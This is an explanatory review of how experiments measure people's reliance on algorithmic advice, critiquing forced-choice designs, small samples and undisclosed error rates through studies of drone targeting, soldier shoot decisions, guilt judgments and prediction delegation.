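# Limits of experiments on human-algorithm decision making: simplified tasks, forced choices and small samples

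## How experiments measure reliance on an algorithm

Human-algorithm decision making is the study of how people decide when a computer system offers them a recommendation. For example, software estimates whether a patient has a disease or whether a borrower will repay a loan, and a person makes the final decision. Involving a person is worthwhile only if they improve the decisions, mostly by catching the software's mistakes without rejecting its correct answers. Much of the evidence on whether people do this comes from short experiments, often with participants untrained in the task.

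Most of these experiments repeat the same kind of trial. The participant sees a case, such as a loan application or a photograph, and must answer a question about it. An algorithm supplies an answer, label or recommendation, which researchers call the advice. The participant then gives a final answer, which the researchers compare with the advice and the truth. The task is usually a forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers, most often two, and cannot abstain, wait or ask for more information.

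Some experiments use a working model. Others use a simulated algorithm, meaning that the researchers write the advice themselves and present it as the output of a working system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments from 2020 to 2025, of which 15 used real models and 7 used simulated ones.

### One step or two

In a one-step design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and answers once. In a two-step design, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or revises the answer. Psychologists call the two-step version the judge-advisor system and first used it to study advice from other people. Most experiments now use it. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they examined and the one-step design in 4, with some using both.

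A trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. The participant reads a profile of a person, predicts one of two outcomes and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and have to pick out the features the AI highlighted, which checks that they read the explanation. Finally, they make the prediction and rate their confidence again.

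A one-step trial records only each participant's final answer. Researchers can use these answers to calculate how often participants agreed with the advice and how often they were right, but not whether a participant who agreed with the algorithm would have given the same answer without it. Adding a comparison group that answers the same cases without advice lets researchers measure the advice's average effect, but they still cannot tell which answers it changed.

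The two-step design records each person's answer before they see the advice, so researchers can tell on each trial whether the person changed their mind. But it can reveal reliance only when the first answer differs from the advice, because someone who keeps an answer that the advice confirms may have relied on the advice or ignored it. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* about their own experiment, in which 46 people used a trained model to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart in fictitious patients.

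Asking people for an answer before showing them the algorithm's advice also changes the task, because they have to examine the case themselves first. This leaves little room for automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Two-step experiments may therefore understate how readily people defer to a recommendation that is on the screen from the start, and are a better model of getting a second opinion.

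### Agreement, switching and weight

Reliance is how far the participant's final answer follows the algorithm's advice. The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of all trials on which the final answer matches the advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice and giving a wrong answer.

The terms over-reliance and under-reliance describe participants' answers without explaining them. A participant who ends up with the algorithm's wrong answer may have shown automation bias, or may have studied the case carefully and made the same mistake. Likewise, a participant who under-relies on the algorithm may have shown algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, or may have had a strong but mistaken view of the case.

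With a two-step design researchers can calculate a switching rate:

switching rate = (trials on which the participant drops the first answer and adopts the advice) ÷ (trials on which the first answer and the advice differ)

When the answer is a number, they can measure something finer, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), a participant guesses that the flight distance between two cities is 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. The weight is the 50 km shift divided by the 100 km gap between the first guess and the advice, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. People overshot the advice in about 6% of cases in the earlier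 literature, and researchers commonly record those weights as 1.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Their definition of advice covers algorithms as well as people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, and 48% when the description suggested it would be good. So people generally give more weight to their own estimate than to the advice.

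Averages like these can mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from a person who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from one who ignores it on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30%. To tell these people apart, researchers need the full spread of weights for each participant, and enough trials to see that spread.

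In a task with only two possible answers, participants cannot move partway toward the advice. On trials where the first answer and the advice differ, the weight given to the advice is either 0 or 1, and its average over those trials is the switching rate. This measure cannot distinguish someone who kept their answer but became less sure of it from someone who ignored the advice. Confidence ratings taken before and after the advice capture part of that difference.

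### Two participants with the same agreement rate

A single rate can leave out a lot, as this invented example shows. Anna and Ben each complete 100 two-answer trials in a two-step design. The advice is wrong on 20 of them, so its error rate (the share of cases in which it is wrong) is 20% and its reliability is 80%.

Before seeing the advice, each is right on 60 of the 80 trials where the advice is right and on 16 of the 20 where it is wrong, for a total of 76. The advice contradicts each of them on 36 trials, 20 where their first answer is wrong and 16 where it is right. Each switches on 16 of those 36 trials and keeps every answer that the advice confirms.

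Anna makes all 16 of her switches towards right advice. Ben makes 4 of his towards right advice and 12 towards wrong advice.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Agreement rate | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Switching rate | 16 of 36 (44%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
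| Right final answers | 92 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Anna ends up better than the algorithm and better than she was alone, while Ben ends up worse than the algorithm and worse than he was alone. Ben would have scored 80 by copying every piece of advice. If only agreement or switching rates were published, the two would appear to have used the algorithm to the same degree.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if advice is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, that person's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. For Anna and Ben's trials, the range is 60% to 100%.

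Definitions of over-reliance also differ. By the usual count, Anna over-relied four times, but on those trials her first answer was already wrong and the advice matched it. Von Felten and colleagues count over-reliance only when a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice. By this stricter definition, Anna's over-reliance is zero and Ben's is 12 out of 16. A one-step experiment records no first answer, so it cannot apply the stricter definition, and over-reliance figures from the two designs are not directly comparable.

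### Sensitivity and response bias

Ben followed 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so whether he switched did not depend on whether the algorithm was right. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling two kinds of case apart, separates sensitivity from response bias. Applied to advice, sensitivity is how well a person tells right advice from wrong advice, and response bias is whether the person leans towards following or rejecting advice.

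The calculation starts from two proportions: H, the share of right advice that the person follows, and F, the share of wrong advice that the person follows. The function z turns each proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z of one half is 0. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Anna's d′ is about 2.5 and Ben's is exactly 0. A negative c means a lean towards agreeing with the algorithm. Anna's c is −0.40 and Ben's is −0.84.

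The distinction between sensitivity and response bias matters most when researchers test a change to the display. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) had 73 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of a series of missions, with advice from a simulated aid that was wrong on 20% of trials. When the screen showed more of the aid's reasoning, students followed correct advice 92% of the time, up from 88%. The fuller display made them more inclined to agree with the aid (response bias went from −0.30 to −0.48), but it didn't measurably improve their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (sensitivity).

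*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for written explanations. The explanations raised the share of appropriate responses (following right advice or rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When most advice is right, anything that makes people agree more often will tend to raise this share, even if it doesn't help them recognize when to object.

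Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of over-reliance mixes up these two problems. Suppose that people with advice do better than people alone but worse than the algorithm alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. If most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, researchers using the usual definition still conclude that they follow it too much.

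To fix this, they define the reliance level as the probability of taking the advice when it differs from one's own answer. They compare it with the level that an ideally rational person with the same information would choose. Points lost by following the advice too often or too seldom are reliance loss, and points lost by following it on the wrong occasions are discrimination loss. Anna and Ben have the same reliance level, so the 24-point difference between them is all discrimination loss. This method is stricter than counting errors, but it also requires each person's unaided answers and a good estimate of how often those answers and the advice are right.

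### Why the experiments are so simple

Internal validity is how well a study supports a claim about cause and effect among the people and conditions it tested. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. Many researchers also use the term ecological validity for how well a result carries over to everyday situations. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, used it more narrowly for how well a perceptual cue predicts a property of the world.

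Researchers use simple tasks mostly for internal validity. When they write the cases and the advice, they can hold everything constant except the feature they want to test. They decide how often the algorithm errs and on which cases, the base rate (how common the thing to be detected is among the cases shown), and any time limit, which affects how much participants can check. If they then assign participants to conditions at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the feature they changed, allowing for chance. A hospital that introduces new software usually changes its staffing, training and mix of patients in the same period, so the software's effect is harder to isolate.

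All the accuracy measures above need a right answer to score against, but in everyday decisions the right answer is often unknown. Jakubik and colleagues note that in practice people see the outcome only of the option they chose. A lender, for example, never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Their experiment used records of real loans but still had to score participants against an estimate of what each decision would have earned.

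Cost also limits who takes part in these experiments. Jakubik and colleagues recruited 121 people through an online platform for a base payment of $1.50 each, plus a bonus, and gave them 12 loan applications to judge after a short training phase. Few research budgets could cover the same number of loan officers.

Some experiments use invented tasks that aren't meant to be realistic. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers, whose tasks ranged from predicting whether a defendant would be re-arrested to recommending medicines for aliens. Anyone can do an invented task, and no participant knows more about it than another. Lai and colleagues also say that the results may not carry over to real applications.

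Three simplifications most limit what these experiments can establish. Participants must give an answer, usually one of two, whereas at work they might wait, order another test or ask a colleague. They often do not know how frequently the algorithm errs. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, told their students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and left them to learn the rest from feedback. Many experiments also have few participants, few trials or both, which lowers their statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists).

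## Forced choices in the laboratory

Two experiments on lethal force show how much the result of a forced choice can depend on the task. In both, participants had to decide whether a target was hostile, with advice from a simulated algorithm. In the American experiment, participants usually changed their answer when the advice contradicted it, but in the Australian one, the advice made no measurable difference.

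### Identifying targets from memory

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 adults online played the role of a drone operator. Each participant completed 12 trials. A trial began with eight aerial photographs of buildings, shown one after another for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. Participants could take as long as they liked, but the photograph gave no clue to the answer.

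The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed on half of the trials and disagreed on the rest, regardless of whether the answer was right. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, heard the robot's opinion a second time, and either fired a missile or withdrew. The researchers never told participants whether their answers were right, but warned them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so withdrawing every time was not a safe choice.

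| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

On the half of trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 points for the students and 24 for the online adults. On the other half, participants almost always kept their answer, so the average loss over all trials was about half as large.

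Random advice is especially harmful to people who are usually right. When the robot contradicted a student, the student's first answer was right about 72% of the time, so a student who always switched to the robot's answer would have been right on about 28% of those trials.

The students did better than that, mainly because they kept their own answer in about four disagreements out of ten. They also switched more often when their first answer was wrong. Their published percentages imply that they dropped about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the online adults gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's statistical model, in which people with right first answers were less likely to switch. The online percentages should therefore be treated as approximate.

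Students who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had also started out more confident in it. Their average confidence was 66, compared with 49 for students who switched. Those who switched were no more confident in the opposite answer, with an average of 48.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI. But their participants could not have discovered that the advice was random. The robot described itself as fallible, but it also claimed to be programmed for this kind of image and agreed with participants on the practice trial. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9.

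The number of disagreements was also a weak clue that the robot's answers were random. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the students' errors, would have disagreed with a typical student on about 4 of the 12 trials. The random robot disagreed on 6, and few people would notice the difference.

The experiment therefore shows that people who are unsure of what they saw will defer to an adviser they believe is competent, but not whether they would keep deferring after catching the adviser making mistakes. Whether switching was unreasonable depends on how reliable they could expect the advice to be.

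The robot's humanlike appearance explains little of the result. Students switched answers about as often when a life-sized robot was in the room as when they saw a projection of it. Online, participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box.

### Shooting at figures on a screen

For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested officer trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, an actor approached or walked past the colleagues and finally brought out an object. The trainee could click a mouse to shoot, which ended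 the clip, or let the clip run out.

The trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the object was a rifle or a gun, and holding fire as correct if it was a camera or a phone.

One set of clips showed a person coming out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothing. The other showed a man or a woman walking past with a gun or a phone. Each version had three copies, one with a correct label, one with an incorrect label and one with no label, which made 24 clips in total. Each trainee saw six clips from each set in random order. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and names objects in video.

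The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. When the labels had no effect, the researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see. They darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 trainees.

They analysed the decisions with logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a clip changes the odds of a correct decision. A positive coefficient means the feature raises those odds. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets and asterisks marking effects the paper reports as statistically significant.

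| | Cabin clips, clear | Cabin clips, blurred | Walking clips, clear | Walking clips, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone, not a weapon | −1.72 (0.18)* | −1.67 (0.22)* | −0.29 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.39)* |
| Civilian clothing | −0.27 (0.15)* | 0.02 (0.21) | | |
| Male figure | | | 0.55 (0.27)* | 0.82 (0.34)* |
| Correct label | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
| No label | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

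None of the label coefficients is statistically significant, and their signs vary from column to column. The object the person held mattered far more. In the clear cabin clips, with military clothing and an incorrect label, the model's estimated probability of a correct decision is 94% when the object was a rifle and 32% when it was a camera. In the blurred clips, the probabilities are 87% and 20%.

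The simple percentages also show little effect of the labels. In the clear round, the trainees were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with incorrect ones. In the blurred round, the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%, so accuracy was highest with incorrect labels. The paper presents these as results for the cabin clips alone, but they appear to cover both sets of clips, because they average to the overall accuracy it reports for each round.

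Many trainees nevertheless felt that the labels had influenced them. In the blurred round, 45% of answers about incorrect labels reported a negative effect on the decision and 22% a positive one. The researchers suggest that trainees rated a label positively when it confirmed what they already thought. The one-step design left no record of what trainees thought before they saw the label, so this explanation remains a guess.

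More than half of the trainees called the scenarios completely or mostly realistic, but they had complaints about the experiment as a whole. The same actors and almost identical clips kept coming back, and some trainees could hardly tell them apart. The enemy was obvious and openly hostile, whereas a real opponent might have been stealthy. Some trainees found the clips too long and felt no urgency. Many also said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake.

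These complaints matter to the result because a person who has 20 seconds to watch an openly hostile figure has little need for a label. The experiment had 81 trainees in total, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

### Did the trainees hesitate to shoot?

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also claim that the trainees tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. They write that in the clear round, the trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. They give 86.0% and 62.8% for the blurred round.

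Their regression model contradicts this. In both sets of clips and both rounds, it estimates lower accuracy when the figure held a harmless object and shooting was therefore the wrong decision, although the difference is not significant in the clear walking clips. In the clear cabin clips, the model implies that trainees shot about two-thirds of the people in military clothing who held a camera and were incorrectly labelled.

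The percentages make sense if they describe the trainees' decisions, and according to its caption, the chart splits the results by participant decision. On this reading, 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right.

The overall accuracy suggests that the percentages describe what trainees did rather than what they should have done. By design, half of the clips showed a weapon, so if the percentages described what trainees should have done, overall accuracy would lie midway between them, at 82.5% in the clear round and 74.4% in the blurred one. The paper reports 77.6% and 69.4%, close to the 77% and 69% expected if the percentages describe what trainees did.

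The corrected reading reverses the conclusion. Trainees shot in roughly 70% of the clips, although shooting was correct in only half. They shot more than 40% of the harmless figures in the clear round and more than half in the blurred round, and they rarely failed to shoot an armed one. In signal detection theory, this is a response bias towards shooting. The text and tables are inconsistent elsewhere too. According to the text, accuracy was lower for male figures than for female ones, but according to the table it was higher.

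Most of the wrongful shots came in the cabin clips, and the researchers attribute the errors there to the camera's unusual shape. The forced choice may have added to them, because a trainee who could not tell what the object was could not call out to the person or ask a colleague for a better view. It is unknown how many would have done so.

### Why the two results differ

The two research teams measured different things, so comparing their results fairly requires a common scale. The Australian team found that accuracy in the clear round differed by less than three points between correct and incorrect labels. For Holbrook and colleagues' students, the percentages work out to a final accuracy of about 91% with right advice and 34% with wrong advice. This 57-point gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in measures.

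The experiments differed in many other ways.

| | Holbrook and colleagues | Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the moment of decision | Memory of a symbol seen for 650 milliseconds | A person and an object on the screen |
| Design | Two-step | One-step |
| Form of the advice | A robot or machine that gave its verdict after the first answer and again before the missile decision | A text label on the video |
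| Error rate | 50% | About 50% of the labels |
| Warning | The robot called itself fallible | The briefing said that labels could be incorrect |
| Chance to notice errors | None | Trainees could compare the label with the object |
| Participants | Students and online adults | Officer trainees |

Ambiguity is the most plausible explanation. The drone operators had to rely on memory and could not look again, so the robot was their only source of new information, whereas the trainees could look at the object itself. Holbrook and colleagues' data support this explanation, since participants deferred to the robot more often when they had been less sure of their first answer. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how hard the images were to remember.

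The blurred round in Australia tested the ambiguity explanation directly and gave it little support. Accuracy fell by eight points and more trainees said that the labels affected them, yet the labels still had no significant effect on their decisions. But the blurring may not have gone far enough, as the trainees could still watch the figure move for 20 seconds. The sample was also small, with only 27 trainees.

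Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also suggest, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, that the warning about incorrect labels may have led trainees to ignore all the labels. They add that people may prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar tool. The warning alone cannot explain the contrast, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants were also told that their adviser could be wrong. The Australian warning may have been more effective because it listed incorrect labels among the things that would vary between clips, so trainees had reason to expect them.

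The warning was probably more effective because trainees could notice errors. A trainee who saw the word for a weapon next to a phone knew at once that the label was wrong. If the label conditions appeared equally often, about half of the labels were wrong, so trainees lost nothing by ignoring them. The drone operators received equally worthless advice but had nothing to check it against.

The effect of the number of steps is harder to assess. The two-step experiment found far more reliance than the one-step experiment, though it should have found less if giving a first answer makes people less likely to defer. But a first answer also gives the adviser something to contradict. Most versions of Holbrook and colleagues' robot told participants that it disagreed and repeated the objection if they held out, which puts more pressure on people than a silent label does.

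Researchers cannot separate these explanations by comparing the two studies, because the studies differ in all these respects at once. The contrast could also come from military training or from the difference between a talking robot and a text label. To identify the cause, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time within a single experiment, for example by showing the Australian clips with and without a request for a first answer. The Australian team's own results also differed, since their 2023 pilot study had suggested that labels do have some influence.

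### What a forced answer leaves out

In both experiments, participants had to choose one of the permitted answers on every trial, even if they would rather have abstained, waited, checked another source or referred the case to someone with more authority.

The researchers counted all the trainees who held fire as making the same decision, though some had presumably concluded that the figure was harmless and others may have been unsure and still waiting when the clip ended. The trainees were free to choose when to shoot, but the published models use only whether they shot, so a quick shot and a reluctant one also count as the same.

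The drone operators had unlimited time but could not use it to gather evidence. When they switched to the robot's answer at a confidence of about 48 out of 100, some may have been persuaded and others guessing. Even an operator who would have asked for another flight over the site had to choose a symbol. The switching rate therefore does not show how many people would have acted on the robot's answer if they had been free to do nothing.

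Forced-choice experiments cannot show whether advice makes people less willing to say that they do not know, because participants must answer every question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could withhold an answer, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, participants with access to the AI answered more questions than those without it, but were right only about a third as often. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less, withheld more answers and got more right.

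This matters for interpreting over-reliance because wrong advice can do harm in two ways. It can replace a right answer, or it can persuade someone to answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. The remedy for the first is a reason to stick to the right answer, and for the second it is permission to say "I don't know".

A middle option can also affect the results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. Participants read seven witness statements that all pointed the same way and saw a simulated algorithm's verdict, which was wrong in the last case. They could confirm the verdict or replace it with a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

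Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong verdict, while 58 gave the answer that the witnesses supported and 67 chose the medium probability. Agudo and colleagues had included the medium option partly to find out whether people who reject wrong advice are right or merely undecided, and a large share were undecided.

If the only options had been "high" and "low", those 67 people would have had to pick one. If all of them had sided with the witnesses, 17% of participants would have followed the wrong advice, compared with 61% if all of them had sided with the algorithm. The same indecision could therefore produce a reassuring result or an alarming one, depending on which way undecided people lean when they have to choose.

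Adding an option can also change how people choose among the existing ones. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose between AI advisers that differed in whether their recommendations or their reasons matched the participant's values. The last part of the study also let participants decline AI help. The researchers note that this option may have changed which adviser people preferred, even among those who still picked one. Similarly, if researchers add "refer to a supervisor" to a two-answer task, participants who don't choose it may still answer differently than before.

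The algorithm can also abstain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment with eight tasks in which one group receives advice on all eight and the other on only six, though participants must still make every choice themselves. Both groups get advice on the last two tasks, so the researchers can test whether an algorithm's earlier abstention affects how readily people accept its later advice.

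### Judging before or after the advice

Agudo and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test the effect of when people see the algorithm's verdict. One group saw the verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the verdict off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the verdict and confirmed or changed it.

In the case where the algorithm was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its verdict were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. In the two cases where the algorithm was right, 35% of those who judged first were correct in both, compared with 63% of those who had seen the verdicts. Seeing the advice first pulled people towards it, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

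Judging first gave people little protection once they saw the wrong verdict. Among those who judged first, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43%. In the other group, 34% had the right answer when they confirmed or changed the verdict, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Yet only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up accepting the wrong verdict. Many of the others settled on the medium probability.

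This fall of 23 points is close to what Holbrook and colleagues found after their robot disagreed. But many of the Spanish participants chose a middle answer, while the drone operators had no such option, so any loss of confidence strong enough to change their answer appeared as a complete reversal. The tasks are too different to prove that the answer format caused this difference, but it is a reason for caution about treating every reversal as a change of belief.

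A larger follow-up with a finer scale gives a different impression. Agudo and colleagues gave 260 people nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and asked them to rate guilt from 0 to 100. When the algorithm was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the algorithm's verdict gave an average of 18, and those who judged after seeing it gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71.

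Wrong advice moved people's judgments by about 10 points, but the average judgments stayed on the correct side of the scale. A forced choice between two answers would have hidden the shift in everyone whose judgment did not cross the midpoint.

The benefit of seeing right advice first was no longer statistically significant in the follow-up. The coarse scale may have exaggerated it, but the researchers had also added cases, recruited from more countries and removed the ambiguous witness statements, so the scale is only one possible reason.

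### Delegating or adjusting a prediction

The response format includes both the order of steps and how much control people have over the final answer. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) varied the amount of control in an online experiment run in Switzerland in 2021 with 292 people, most of them students. Participants predicted American high school students' percentile ranks in a national mathematics test from nine facts about each student.

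Before each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a real statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that they never differed by more than two percentiles. In one group, the chosen source's estimate became the participant's prediction. In the other, the estimate was already filled in, and the participant could submit or change it.

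People who had to hand over the decision chose the model 66% of the time, while those who could change its estimate chose the model 7 percentage points more often. A researcher who offered only full delegation would therefore have measured less willingness to use an algorithm than a researcher who let people keep some control.

Control did not improve the predictions. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, and their final predictions were wrong by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when people delegated, a statistically significant but small difference. People were slightly less likely to change an estimate that was badly wrong (60%) than one that was closer to the truth (64%), and when they did change a badly wrong one, they moved it by less.

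Sele and Chugunova conclude that their participants failed to act as an emergency brake, but the task gave them little chance to do so. Participants had only the same nine facts as the model, so they could not tell when a student had done much better or worse than those facts suggest, which is the usual cause of a large error. An admissions officer might ask for a school report or interview the applicant, but the participants could only submit a number.

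The experiment shows that people with no extra information tend to make an algorithm's estimates slightly worse. It does not test whether people who can look for more information would catch the algorithm's large errors, which is the usual reason for putting a person in charge.

### The case for simple tasks

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues defend the simplicity of their clips by arguing that it kept out confounding factors, meaning other differences that could explain a result. For example, the researchers staged the same scene with different objects, so they could trace the wrongful shots at people with cameras to the object. In footage from a real patrol, the people with cameras might also have stood further away or moved differently.

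The random advice in the drone experiment has a similar advantage. A working algorithm tends to err on difficult cases, where people are also unsure, so it is hard to tell whether a mistake came from the advice or from the case. Holbrook and colleagues' robot disagreed on half of the trials regardless of the image, so the researchers could attribute the switching to the disagreement. They acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, but they wanted participants to feel that the stakes were grave.

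Forced answers also make people easier to compare. If participants may skip cases, a cautious person will answer only the easy ones and appear more accurate than a bold person with the same ability. Some real decisions end in a two-way choice, such as whether a gunner fires. The forced choice is a fair model of that last moment, but not of the whole decision.

The Australian team's defence has limits. Different trainees watched the clear and blurred footage, and they differed in their year of study, ethics training and experience of similar scenarios, so the comparison had confounding factors. The simplicity of the task also contributed to distrust. The researchers reused the same actors and scenes to keep the clips alike, and trainees who had spotted one wrong label said they distrusted the later ones. Showing the clips in random order spread this distrust evenly over the different kinds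 of clip but could not remove it. Many trainees may have stopped considering the labels by the later clips.

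## Experiments that disclose or withhold the error rate

Someone who disagrees with an algorithm has to judge which of them is more likely to be wrong. In both lethal-force experiments, participants had to guess, because they knew the advice could be wrong but not how often.

Experiments differ in what they reveal about the algorithm's errors, and it is easy to confuse four conditions:

- The researchers say nothing about errors.
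- They warn that errors occur, without saying how often.
- They state an error rate, or its complement, the algorithm's reliability.
- They let participants learn the rate from feedback, by showing them after each trial whether the advice was right.

People learn little about the error rate from a warning that the advice may be wrong, because the warning is true whether the algorithm errs in one case out of a hundred or in half of them. Researchers can also combine these conditions. Tatasciore and colleagues gave their students both a warning and feedback, and some researchers state one error rate while participants experience another.

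### When to follow advice that contradicts one's own answer

Suppose a task has two equally likely answers. A person working alone is right with probability h, and the algorithm is right with probability r. Their errors are independent, so the algorithm is equally likely to err whether the person is right or wrong.

The two can disagree in two ways. The algorithm is right and the person wrong with probability r(1 − h), and the person is right and the algorithm wrong with probability (1 − r)h. When they disagree, therefore:

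probability that the advice is right = r(1 − h) ÷ [r(1 − h) + (1 − r)h]

For a person who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Algorithm's reliability (r) | Probability that contradicting advice is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |

The probability exceeds one half exactly when r is greater than h. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the person has no other information, they should follow the algorithm whenever it is more reliable than they are.

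The value h is an average, but people are surer of some cases than of others. If their confidence is accurate, they can use it in place of h. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer should keep it when an algorithm with a reliability of 0.8 disagrees, because the algorithm is then right only 17% of the time. Someone who is 55% sure should switch, because the algorithm is then right 77% of the time.

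Real errors are rarely independent, since a blurred photograph is hard for people and software alike. Let w be the probability that both are wrong about the same case. The formula becomes:

probability that the advice is right = (1 − h − w) ÷ [(1 − h − w) + (1 − r − w)]

In an example where a person is right 70% of the time (h = 0.7) and an algorithm 80% of the time (r = 0.8), independent errors mean that both are wrong 6% of the time (w = 0.06). When only one of them is right, the probability that it is the algorithm is then 0.63. If they share more of their errors and w rises to 0.15, that probability rises to 0.75. However many errors they share, the algorithm's advice is the better bet on average whenever r exceeds h.

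The assumption of equally likely answers matters more. Suppose only one figure in ten is armed, and the person and the algorithm each keep the same accuracy for armed and unarmed figures. If the algorithm reports a weapon and the person sees none, the calculation is:

- armed figure: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024
- unarmed figure: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126

The algorithm is right in only 16% of the disagreements where it reports a weapon and the person sees none, but in 94% of those where the person sees a weapon and the algorithm reports none. It is right in 63% of all disagreements, but a person who knows that weapons are rare should treat the two kinds very differently.

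### Following wrong advice can be a reasonable guess

The usual measure of over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that a participant follows, can be high even when the participant uses the best available strategy. A participant who is right 70% of the time, receives advice that is right 80% of the time, and cannot tell the good advice from the bad does best by following all of it. They will be right on 80% of trials, but their over-reliance rate will be 100% because they will also follow every piece of wrong advice.

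Participants who don't know r have to act on what they expect it to be. Under the simple assumptions above, only the mean of a participant's beliefs about r matters at the first disagreement. Someone who thinks the algorithm's reliability is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.95 has a mean of 0.775, and should follow the algorithm if they are right less than 77.5% of the time on their own.

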